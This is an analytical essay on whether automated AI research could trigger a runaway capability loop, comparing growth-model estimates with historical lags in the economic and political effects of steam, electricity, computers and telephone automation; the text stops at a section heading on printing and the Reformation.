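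The formula can also overestimate the speedup when work happens in parallel. If two teams work side by side for 50 days and a tool makes one team's task instant, the project still takes 50 days.

Finally, f can rise as people automate more kinds of work. By the late 1930s machines cut more than half of Britain's coal, which overcame much of the loop's old shortage of labour. But output never returned to its 1913 level, largely because demand had fallen as foreign customers found other suppliers and ships switched to oil.

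## Whether AI research can become a runaway loop

Engelbart's tools sped up only part of the work of making better tools, but AI systems could eventually speed up nearly all of the work of making better AI systems, because most of that work is reading, coding and running experiments on computers. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge a company's research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

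Arguments for a runaway loop focus on software, which includes AI training data and algorithms as well as code. A company can use improved software for further research almost immediately, without waiting for new chips. As AI systems take over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of it than the last.

Automated AI researchers could far outnumber the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests of AI research lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the range they consider plausible is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems would need no more computing power to run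 than today's, and it doesn't account for how much useful work so many researchers could find to do.

### A model of the loop

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

progress = constant × (research labour)^λ × (software level)^(1 − β)

Progress here means how fast the software level rises. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. When it is lower, progress less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improve the software by the same percentage every year. When β is 1, they add the same amount every year, so the percentage shrinks.

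Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour is proportional to the software level. The equation then becomes

progress = constant × (software level)^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation from the first section, with p = 1 + λ − β. Each time the software level doubles, the extra researchers multiply its percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. The percentage growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

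Researchers usually express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After full automation, progress speeds up as long as r stays above 1. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns are 1.5, but Ord's r is 1.2. Each number is above 1 whenever the other is, so confusing them changes the estimate of how fast growth accelerates, but not whether it does.

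The model works better for extra copies of an AI researcher than for extra intelligence. Better software may produce smarter systems instead of more of them, and nobody knows how many additional researchers a given gain in intelligence is worth. Chan and colleagues admit that treating the two as proportional is questionable. Ord therefore calls the process the model describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use the research to raise intelligence whenever that worked better.

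### Estimates of the returns

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed far more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. In the model, this means that β is above zero. The finding doesn't rule out an acceleration, because those fields had to recruit people to do more research. A better variety of wheat, for example, can't help develop the next one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year and estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast.

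If a field has grown steadily, a forecaster can estimate r by dividing the doubling time of research effort by that of software efficiency. If research effort doubles every 12 months and software efficiency every 8, r is 1.5. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used this method in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), measuring research effort by the number of people who had published in a subfield. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table shows two of them beside an earlier estimate for computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. The figures come from a list in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

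| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The range for Ho and Whitfill's remaining subfield is 0.38 to 2.71, which is compatible with anything from progress that quickly dies out to progress that accelerates sharply.

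The historical estimates may also be too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, because computing power grew quickly throughout the period and some software improvements help only at large scale. Tadepalli cites experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained old AI designs with and without particular improvements. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 from changes that do not.

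Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most of them ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, counting only the number of researchers undervalues smarter systems.

### From the returns to the sample question

Chan and colleagues average across the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of the software level then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Progress would pass ten times its starting pace by the ninth doubling, about 17 months after full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

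The 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, and a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ and adjusts β to keep r at 1.39.

| λ | β | Time from full automation to ten times the pace |
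|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 months |

The calculation may also underestimate the speed of progress, because it assumes that the automated workforce starts at the pace of the human one. Millions of AI researchers might sharply increase that pace on the first day.

The answer to the sample question is "yes" only if progress reaches the tenfold pace by the end of 2029. If the climb to that pace takes 17 months, a company would have to fully automate its research by about the end of July 2028. If it takes 37 months, the deadline is the end of November 2026. Both deadlines are a year earlier if the forecaster also requires two consecutive six-month periods at the higher pace.

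Partial automation could relax these deadlines. If it had already doubled the pace before the last human tasks disappeared, only a fivefold increase would remain. With λ at 1.40, that would take about eight months, so full automation could come as late as April 2029.

Software also accounts for only part of AI progress, since developers keep adding chips. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software produced 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon. If the same share applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index and the supply of chips keeps growing as before, software progress has to run about 21 times as fast to make total progress ten times as fast. In the model, software progress takes only about one month longer to reach 21 times its earlier speed than to reach ten times, because by then each doubling lasts about two weeks. The difference matters much more if something prevents doublings that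 short.

Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's time horizon that AI systems could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. This falls short of full automation, because such systems may still need people to choose the projects or rescue those that fail. The answer to the sample question is therefore "yes" only if automation arrives near the early end of current expectations and r stays well above 1.

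### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to test ideas as well as to think of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on the final training of models. If experiments are the scarce input, adding researchers only increases the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

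Better algorithms do not automatically let a company run more experiments. Suppose that a useful experiment always needs 1% of the computing power of the largest training run, and that a company can run 100 experiments a month. A more efficient algorithm lets the company train a stronger model on the same chips. But each experiment for that model still needs 1% of the computing power used to train it, so the company can still run only 100 a month.

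In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used AI companies' responses to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how easily researchers can make up for scarce experiments. Their estimates range from hardly at all to quite easily. According to Chan and colleagues, these limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

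It is an open question whether AI researchers have to test their ideas on large models. Developers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might learn to extrapolate further. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and comparing their results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

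A company can also buy more chips with the money its AI systems earn. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an additional loop and note that it already operates inside AI companies. It could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it would run more slowly because it requires building chips and data centres.

### Training data and narrow progress

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that a computer can verify. This method suits AI research, because an AI system can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. It is less suited to biology, where checking an answer may require a slow or expensive experiment.

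AI systems might therefore become much better at AI research without improving equally at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The software loop can run even if only the narrow ones accelerate. It could then produce AI systems that are extraordinary at programming and mathematics long before it produced one far beyond human ability in general.

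The same unevenness can occur inside AI research. Some of the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations might already use half of a chip's capacity, so even perfect versions could run only twice as fast. If AI systems are good at improving these programs but poor at finding new model designs, progress will speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", so a few months of rapid improvement would be weak evidence that it will last.

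### Tasks that resist automation

The 17-month calculation starts from full automation, but companies will automate some research tasks long before others. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that are hard to automate "weak links", and argued in a 2026 working paper that they restrain explosive growth. The 1 ÷ (1 − f) limit from the previous section is the extreme case, in which no amount of extra work on the automated tasks can make up for the tasks that still need people.

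Tadepalli models research in which people always do some of the tasks. His model has two variables. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much of that work they do per unit of computing power. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks quickly, but the tasks left to people hold up the research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

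In the model, a runaway loop does not require full automation, as long as the human share of tasks shrinks quickly enough. Suppose that share has fallen to 10%. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, research could run at most ten times as fast as before. Tadepalli's central assumption, that tasks can partly substitute for one another, raises the ceiling to about 370 times, although reaching it would take unlimited AI labour. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek similarly found in 2026, using a model that includes hardware, that sufficiently fast automation could in principle set off an explosion despite the remaining human tasks.

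To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli used 96 of METR's test tasks that had recorded completion times for skilled people. He assumed that AI systems automate research tasks from shortest to longest and that task lengths are distributed as in METR's tests. On those assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and three doublings leave 6% of it. The first assumption would fail if real research contains short tasks that AI systems handle badly, as it may. One example is judging which of two ideas deserves a month of computing time.

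He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Capability improved fast enough in 85% of them and efficiency in 56%, but both did in only 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the literature. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could stop an explosion, and research judgement better than any human's, which could drive one.

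Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations, which is his more useful finding. His central estimate for the returns on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

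### Training time and growth to infinity

Training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If each round of the loop still needed a three-month training run, keeping up that pace would require every new model to be about 100 times as efficient as its predecessor. If each were four times as efficient, efficiency would double about every six weeks, which is three times today's pace.

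Developers can work around this by improving a model after its initial training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

Ord worked out how a minimum generation time would affect the loop. His theorem covers a loop that advances in separate rounds. It shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total and the total gains grow without limit.

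A loop runs away only if its generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. The table compares two loops whose first round takes a year.

| Rounds completed | Total time if rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years | Total time if rounds take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 1.998 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | just under 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 years | just under 2 years |

In the middle column, the total time keeps growing forever, so the loop completes only finitely many rounds by any given date. Even enormous gains in each round could not take it to infinity by then. In the right-hand column, each round takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, so adding the same small amount each time would be enough to reach infinity. Ord concludes that growth to infinity depends much more on shortening the rounds than on enlarging the gains.

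He thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If the first round took three months and each later round were 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months. But if no round could take less than a week, the shortening would stop after about 25 rounds, roughly 28 months in.

Growth after that depends on how much each round adds. If rounds add a fixed amount, growth becomes linear, and if they add a fixed proportion, it becomes exponential. If the proportion itself kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential, though always finite. Ord finds a fixed proportion quite plausible. He describes an explosion that starts from exponential progress at human speed, accelerates while AI systems shorten the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually levels off.

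The theorem also implies that measuring returns over a finite period cannot settle whether growth would reach infinity, whether those returns are high or low, because the answer depends on every future round. Ord still counts an accelerating response to better AI as evidence for an explosion, but he would also track how quickly the returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report those times. The sample question does not depend on whether growth reaches infinity, but it depends heavily on how short a round can get.

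### How strong the loop is now

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a system able to design its own successor without people has not arrived and is not inevitable. Tadepalli explains how the company calculated that AI had automated 26% of its research and development as of August 2026. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Because it published only the totals, outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining tasks are bottlenecks. If the other 74% stayed as slow as before, completing the 26% instantly would make the whole at most 1.35 times as fast.

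Measures of output look more dramatic. AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and the lines each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. People estimated their own productivity gains at about fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, and at 1.4-fold to twofold in a METR survey of technical workers. Meanwhile, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been linear since September 2024.

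Cunningham and colleagues combined such figures to test whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that progress would speed up without any more people or chips. They estimate that raising the index by one point requires software to be about 15% more efficient. They assume that efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling every year, so efficiency rises roughly in proportion to effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since AI coding agents launched, which is too little, but they think it has been rising.

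Their verdict depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. The table keeps their other figures and changes only that one.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The sixfold rate is the estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used in the first section, and Cunningham and colleagues list the tenfold rate themselves. The loop would be almost exactly at the threshold at the sixfold rate and already past it at the tenfold rate.

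Two other weaknesses in the calculation may make the loop look stronger than it is. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at about 9% a point, but a twofold gain would give only 4.4%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean the returns to that effort were lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

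In a research note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

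## How long new technologies took to change work and wages

Steam and electricity both took decades to raise productivity across the economy, and people who expect slow change from AI often cite those delays. The delays measure how long a technology takes to spread, so they help forecast when AI will change the wider economy, but not how fast AI itself will improve. AI could improve through a feedback loop inside a few companies for some time without changing anyone else's job.

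### Four dates for each technology

A forecaster can avoid much confusion by writing down four dates for a technology: when someone invented it, when it worked well enough for ordinary users, when it reached about half of its market, and when it clearly affected productivity or pay.

| | Steam in Britain | Electricity in US factories | Computers in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1769 (Watt's engine) | 1882 (Edison starts selling power) | 1971 (first microprocessor) |
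| Useful performance | 1840s (high-pressure engines for mills) | 1885 (reliable motors above one horsepower) | about 1980 (spreadsheets and word processors) |
| Wide adoption | 1830s (half of all horsepower) | 1919 (half of factory power) | about 1997 (half of workers use one) |
| Clear effect on productivity | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001 |
| From invention to effect | about 80 years | about 40 years | about 25 years |

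The milestones in a technology's spread need not come in order. Steam supplied nearly half of Britain's horsepower by 1830, before high-pressure engines made sense for textile mills, but Britain then used little power of any kind. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, put steam and water at 160,000 horsepower each in 1830. One steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Better boilers and higher pressures cut that to £8 by 1870, when steam supplied over 2 million horsepower. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of it.

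The steady shortening of the lags in the last row depends on the choice of starting events. If steam begins with Newcomen's engine of 1712, its lag grows to about 140 years. If computers begin with ENIAC, an American machine unveiled in 1946, their lag is 50 years, longer than electricity's. Estimates of the end date also vary. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the same research, put steam's peak effect about 100 years after Watt, whereas the working paper gave a lag of about 80. The 100-year and 80-year lags roughly match the end and the start of the 1850–70 peak. Applying the table's lags to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 dates AI's effect on productivity anywhere between 2047 and 2102.

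How long a technology takes to show an effect also depends on what counts as a clear effect. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts estimated how much each technology added to the yearly growth of output per worker, through extra equipment and through cheaper production of that equipment or its services. Steam added 0.01 percentage points a year before 1800 and 0.38 at its peak. Computers and telecommunications already added 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, half of American productivity growth in that period, but few people noticed because total growth was slow. Their contribution rose to 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001, when total growth also sped up. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon.

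The best evidence that lags have shortened comes from a much larger sample. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The lags averaged 47 years, and newer technologies spread faster throughout the period, long before the internet. The average was 45 years in the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), and 41 in *How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization that added newer technologies.

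Forecasters can easily misuse these averages. An adoption lag is the time a technology takes to arrive in a country, and *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats this separately from how intensively people then use it. The average also includes many poor countries that waited far longer than the United States. The lags had a standard deviation of 39 years, and differences between technologies explained three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

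People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release, so the arrival lag for AI chatbots was close to zero. It is still uncertain how much of their work employers will reorganise around AI. Electricity is the best-documented case of a delay in reorganising work around a new technology.

### Why electric factories took forty years

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the slow payoff from computers with that from electric power. Edison's light bulb and the first power stations appeared between 1879 and 1881, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

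*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine in a steam-powered factory turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, or let the mill use power from a distant river, but the work did not change. Next, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft.

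The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order that materials passed through them, usually on a single floor. Buildings could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support the shafts, and workers could alter one section without stopping the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

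Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electric power. Replacing factories that still worked was rarely profitable, and electricity from public suppliers became much cheaper only after about 1914. Many firms built new plants in the 1920s because conditions for investment were good.

David and Wright attribute the surge to changes in the labour market as well as to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced staff just as the new factories became available. If David and Wright are right, the forty-year lag partly reflects the timing of the war, so we should not treat it as a property of electricity, let alone of technology in general.

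The mechanism that slowed earlier technologies is a better guide to AI than the number of years they took. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval resembles the mill at Taftville. The staff may write faster, but if approvals take up most of a customer's three-week wait for a decision, the customer will still wait nearly three weeks.

### Engels' pause

Pay was high in the electric factories of the 1920s, but British workers fared much worse a century earlier. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compared growth in output per worker with growth in real wages (pay adjusted for prices).

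| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, just as the pause was ending. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840. Someone who started work in 1780 would have been too old to benefit by the time pay caught up. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth.

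Allen argues that the new inventions increased demand for machines and buildings, which made capital more profitable. Owners saved and invested much of their profit. Once they had built enough capital to suit the new technology, wages began to rise with productivity. Other historians give more weight to bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high by restricting grain imports. To the extent that they are right, the pause in wage growth was bad luck and has less bearing on AI.

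Economic historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark calculates that wages grew faster than Allen's source indicates and that output grew more slowly. On Clark's figures, manual workers' incomes rose much more than output per person, so there was no pause in wage growth to explain. Allen rejects both of Clark's series and uses Charles Feinstein's wage index. Historians also disagree about who lost out as profits rose, since some estimates show a fall in landowners' rents and little change in labour's share.

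Steam cannot have caused much of the pause in wage growth. In Allen's figures, wages were flattest between 1800 and 1830, when steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth. New textile machines were among the inventions that mattered then, and inventors had first developed the main machines for other sources of power. A forecaster who waits until AI measurably raises national productivity before looking for losses among workers could therefore look too late.

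Later episodes do not follow a consistent pattern. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that average real wages in Britain and America were flat again after 1970, while output per worker kept growing and wages became more unequal. Computers spread in those years, but so did international trade and service work. A forecast of AI's effect on pay needs a separate argument about how scarce workers will be, because technology alone has not determined wages.

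### The telephone operators

National averages cannot show what happens to the people whose jobs a machine takes over. The best historical evidence on this comes from James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who studied American telephone operators in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). In the early twentieth century, an operator, usually a young woman, connected each call by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network so callers could dial for themselves.

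AT&T converted different cities to dialling in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare how young women's work changed in cities that converted with how it changed over the same period in cities that still relied on operators. This helped them separate the effect of dialling from national changes, such as a depression or a shift in fashion, that would affect both groups. They also used family-history records to follow individual operators from one census to the next, which is usually hard for women of the period because many changed their surnames when they married.

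After a conversion, the number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, women who had already been operators there were more likely than operators elsewhere to have stopped working, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The overall employment rate did not fall among young women who came of age after the conversion. More of them became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants and other services.

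This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but conditions were favourable because operators were a small share of working women, office work was expanding, and the conversions were spread over two decades. AI could affect many office occupations at once, including some that absorbed the former operators' successors. A fast takeoff might also compress the equivalent of AT&T's conversions into a few years.

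AT&T chose to automate slowly. Inventors had produced automatic switches around 1890, but the company did not finish replacing manual exchanges until the late 1970s. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to the many other parts of the business that had developed around the operators. AT&T first had to adapt those parts and the switches to each other, and automating small exchanges was not worth the expense until equipment became cheaper. Although AT&T was a very large company with skilled engineers, its experience was similar to that of thousands of factory owners.

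### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, with the economic effects taking decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods may improve quickly while product development and adoption stay slow.

Their argument differs by type of use. Where mistakes are dangerous, users and regulators demand evidence before they rely on a system. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. For similar reasons, driverless cars had to improve through long experience on real roads. In less dangerous work, the obstacle is closer to the one David described,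 because firms have to change jobs, procedures and habits before they gain much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against inferring rapid change from the number of users. In an August 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but the results implied that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the distinction between trying a tool and relying on it still holds. Economists draw the same distinction between a technology's arrival and how intensively people use it.

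One reply is that AI can do part of the work of adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system can itself write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and teach employees to follow them. The formula for partial automation from the section on earlier feedback loops gives a rough estimate of the time saved. Suppose a firm needs ten years to reorganise without AI. If AI makes 70% of that work instant and the rest must still happen in sequence, the firm needs three years.

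The remaining 30% might include negotiations with staff, a regulator's approval and the time customers take to trust the result. Better AI may shorten some of these, but it has no obvious way to speed up a trial that must follow patients for two years. New companies can avoid part of the problem by organising around AI from the start, just as owners of new factories in the 1920s had no old shafts to keep. These companies would still need customers and, in medicine or banking, licences.

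A second reply is that a takeoff inside AI companies need not wait for anyone else to adopt the technology, because the companies can use new systems in their own research immediately. This reply is persuasive for the sample question, since progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index could reach ten times its 2026 pace while most offices worked much as they do now. It is weaker over a longer period, because revenue from customers helps buy the chips that further research needs.

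The dispute is therefore partly about which quantity to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about hospitals and factories supports a forecast of slow change in wages and output. It supports a forecast of slow progress in AI capabilities only if AI research also depends on steps that nobody can speed up, such as large experiments or feedback from real users.

### What firms and young workers show so far

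The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in any of their business functions during the past two weeks. About 18% said they had in November 2025, and about 22% in July 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable with older ones because the Bureau used to ask only about AI used to produce goods or services.

Two observations are too few to establish a trend, but they can be projected forward under different assumptions. If the share keeps rising by four points every eight months, it will reach half of firms in early 2031. If it follows an S-curve, on which adoption speeds up until the halfway point, it will reach half around the end of 2029. Rounding in the two percentages could move the S-curve date to anywhere between early 2029 and early 2031. Even the latest of these dates would make adoption faster than it was for factory motors, which took about 36 years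 from their first use to supply half of factory power.

That comparison overstates AI adoption, because a firm counts as a user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot. The electricity figures measured the share of all power that came from electric motors. An equivalent for AI would be the share of working hours or completed tasks that depend on it. The survey's headline figure also weights every firm equally, so it mostly describes small businesses, although large ones employ more people.

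The most widely discussed evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, and the fall in employment was concentrated in jobs where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

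The cause is disputed. Interest rates began to rise in early 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so employers might have hired fewer young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing occupations within the same firm, and they found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies. These checks account for firms that cut back across all jobs, but they account less well for firms that responded to higher borrowing costs by cutting junior technical jobs first.

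Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole American workforce in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared with how quickly it changed after computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in those earlier periods, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against widespread disruption by 2025. It is consistent with the Stanford finding, because workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are too small a group to change the national figures much.

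*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Their earnings and recorded hours had not changed measurably, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover chatbots but not the systems that can now carry out long tasks on their own. An average over existing workers would also not show whether firms had stopped hiring beginners.

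In the telephone study, when a city lost most of its operator jobs, young women's overall employment did not fall, because they found other work. A fall in the number of young programmers could mean that graduates are unemployed, or that they have taken other jobs at similar or lower pay. Payroll records for exposed occupations cannot show which has happened, so researchers would also need to follow the people who would previously have entered those occupations.

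Makrehchi proposes to say that AI has broken with earlier technologies if it overwhelms labour markets, education and law within months, rather than leaving them years to adapt. Applying this test requires numerical thresholds. A forecaster could, for example, require that employment among all workers aged 22 to 25 fall by five percentage points relative to older workers within twelve months, and fall most among those trained for occupations exposed to AI. A recession could still produce some of that pattern, so the forecaster would also need to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with cities.

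## How new technologies disturbed politics and how governments responded

AT&T replaced its telephone operators without any political upheaval, but other technologies have contributed to religious wars, riots and an arms race. To forecast how politics might respond to a fast AI takeoff, it helps to consider separately the time from an invention to open conflict and the time from that conflict to a lasting political response.

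| | Printing in the German lands | Threshing machines in England | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | about 1450 (Gutenberg's press) | 1786 (Meikle's machine) | 1938 (discovery of fission) |
| What changed | Books became far cheaper | One worker could do the threshing of five | One bomb could destroy a city |
| Who gained | Protestant preachers, princes and town councils | Farmers and landowners | The United States, then the Soviet Union |
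| Who lost | Catholic clergy | Farm labourers | States without the bomb |
| Open conflict | 1517 (Luther's theses) | 1830 (Swing riots) | 1945 (Hiroshima) |
| First lasting response | 1555 (Peace of Augsburg) | 1832 (Reform Act) | 1963 (partial test ban) |
| Invention to conflict | 67 years | 44 years | under 7 years |
| Conflict to response | 38 years | under 2 years | 18 years |

Conflict came sooner in each successive case, but three hand-picked cases can't establish a trend. The time from conflict to response shows no trend and seems to have depended mainly on who had to agree.

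### Printing and the Reformation

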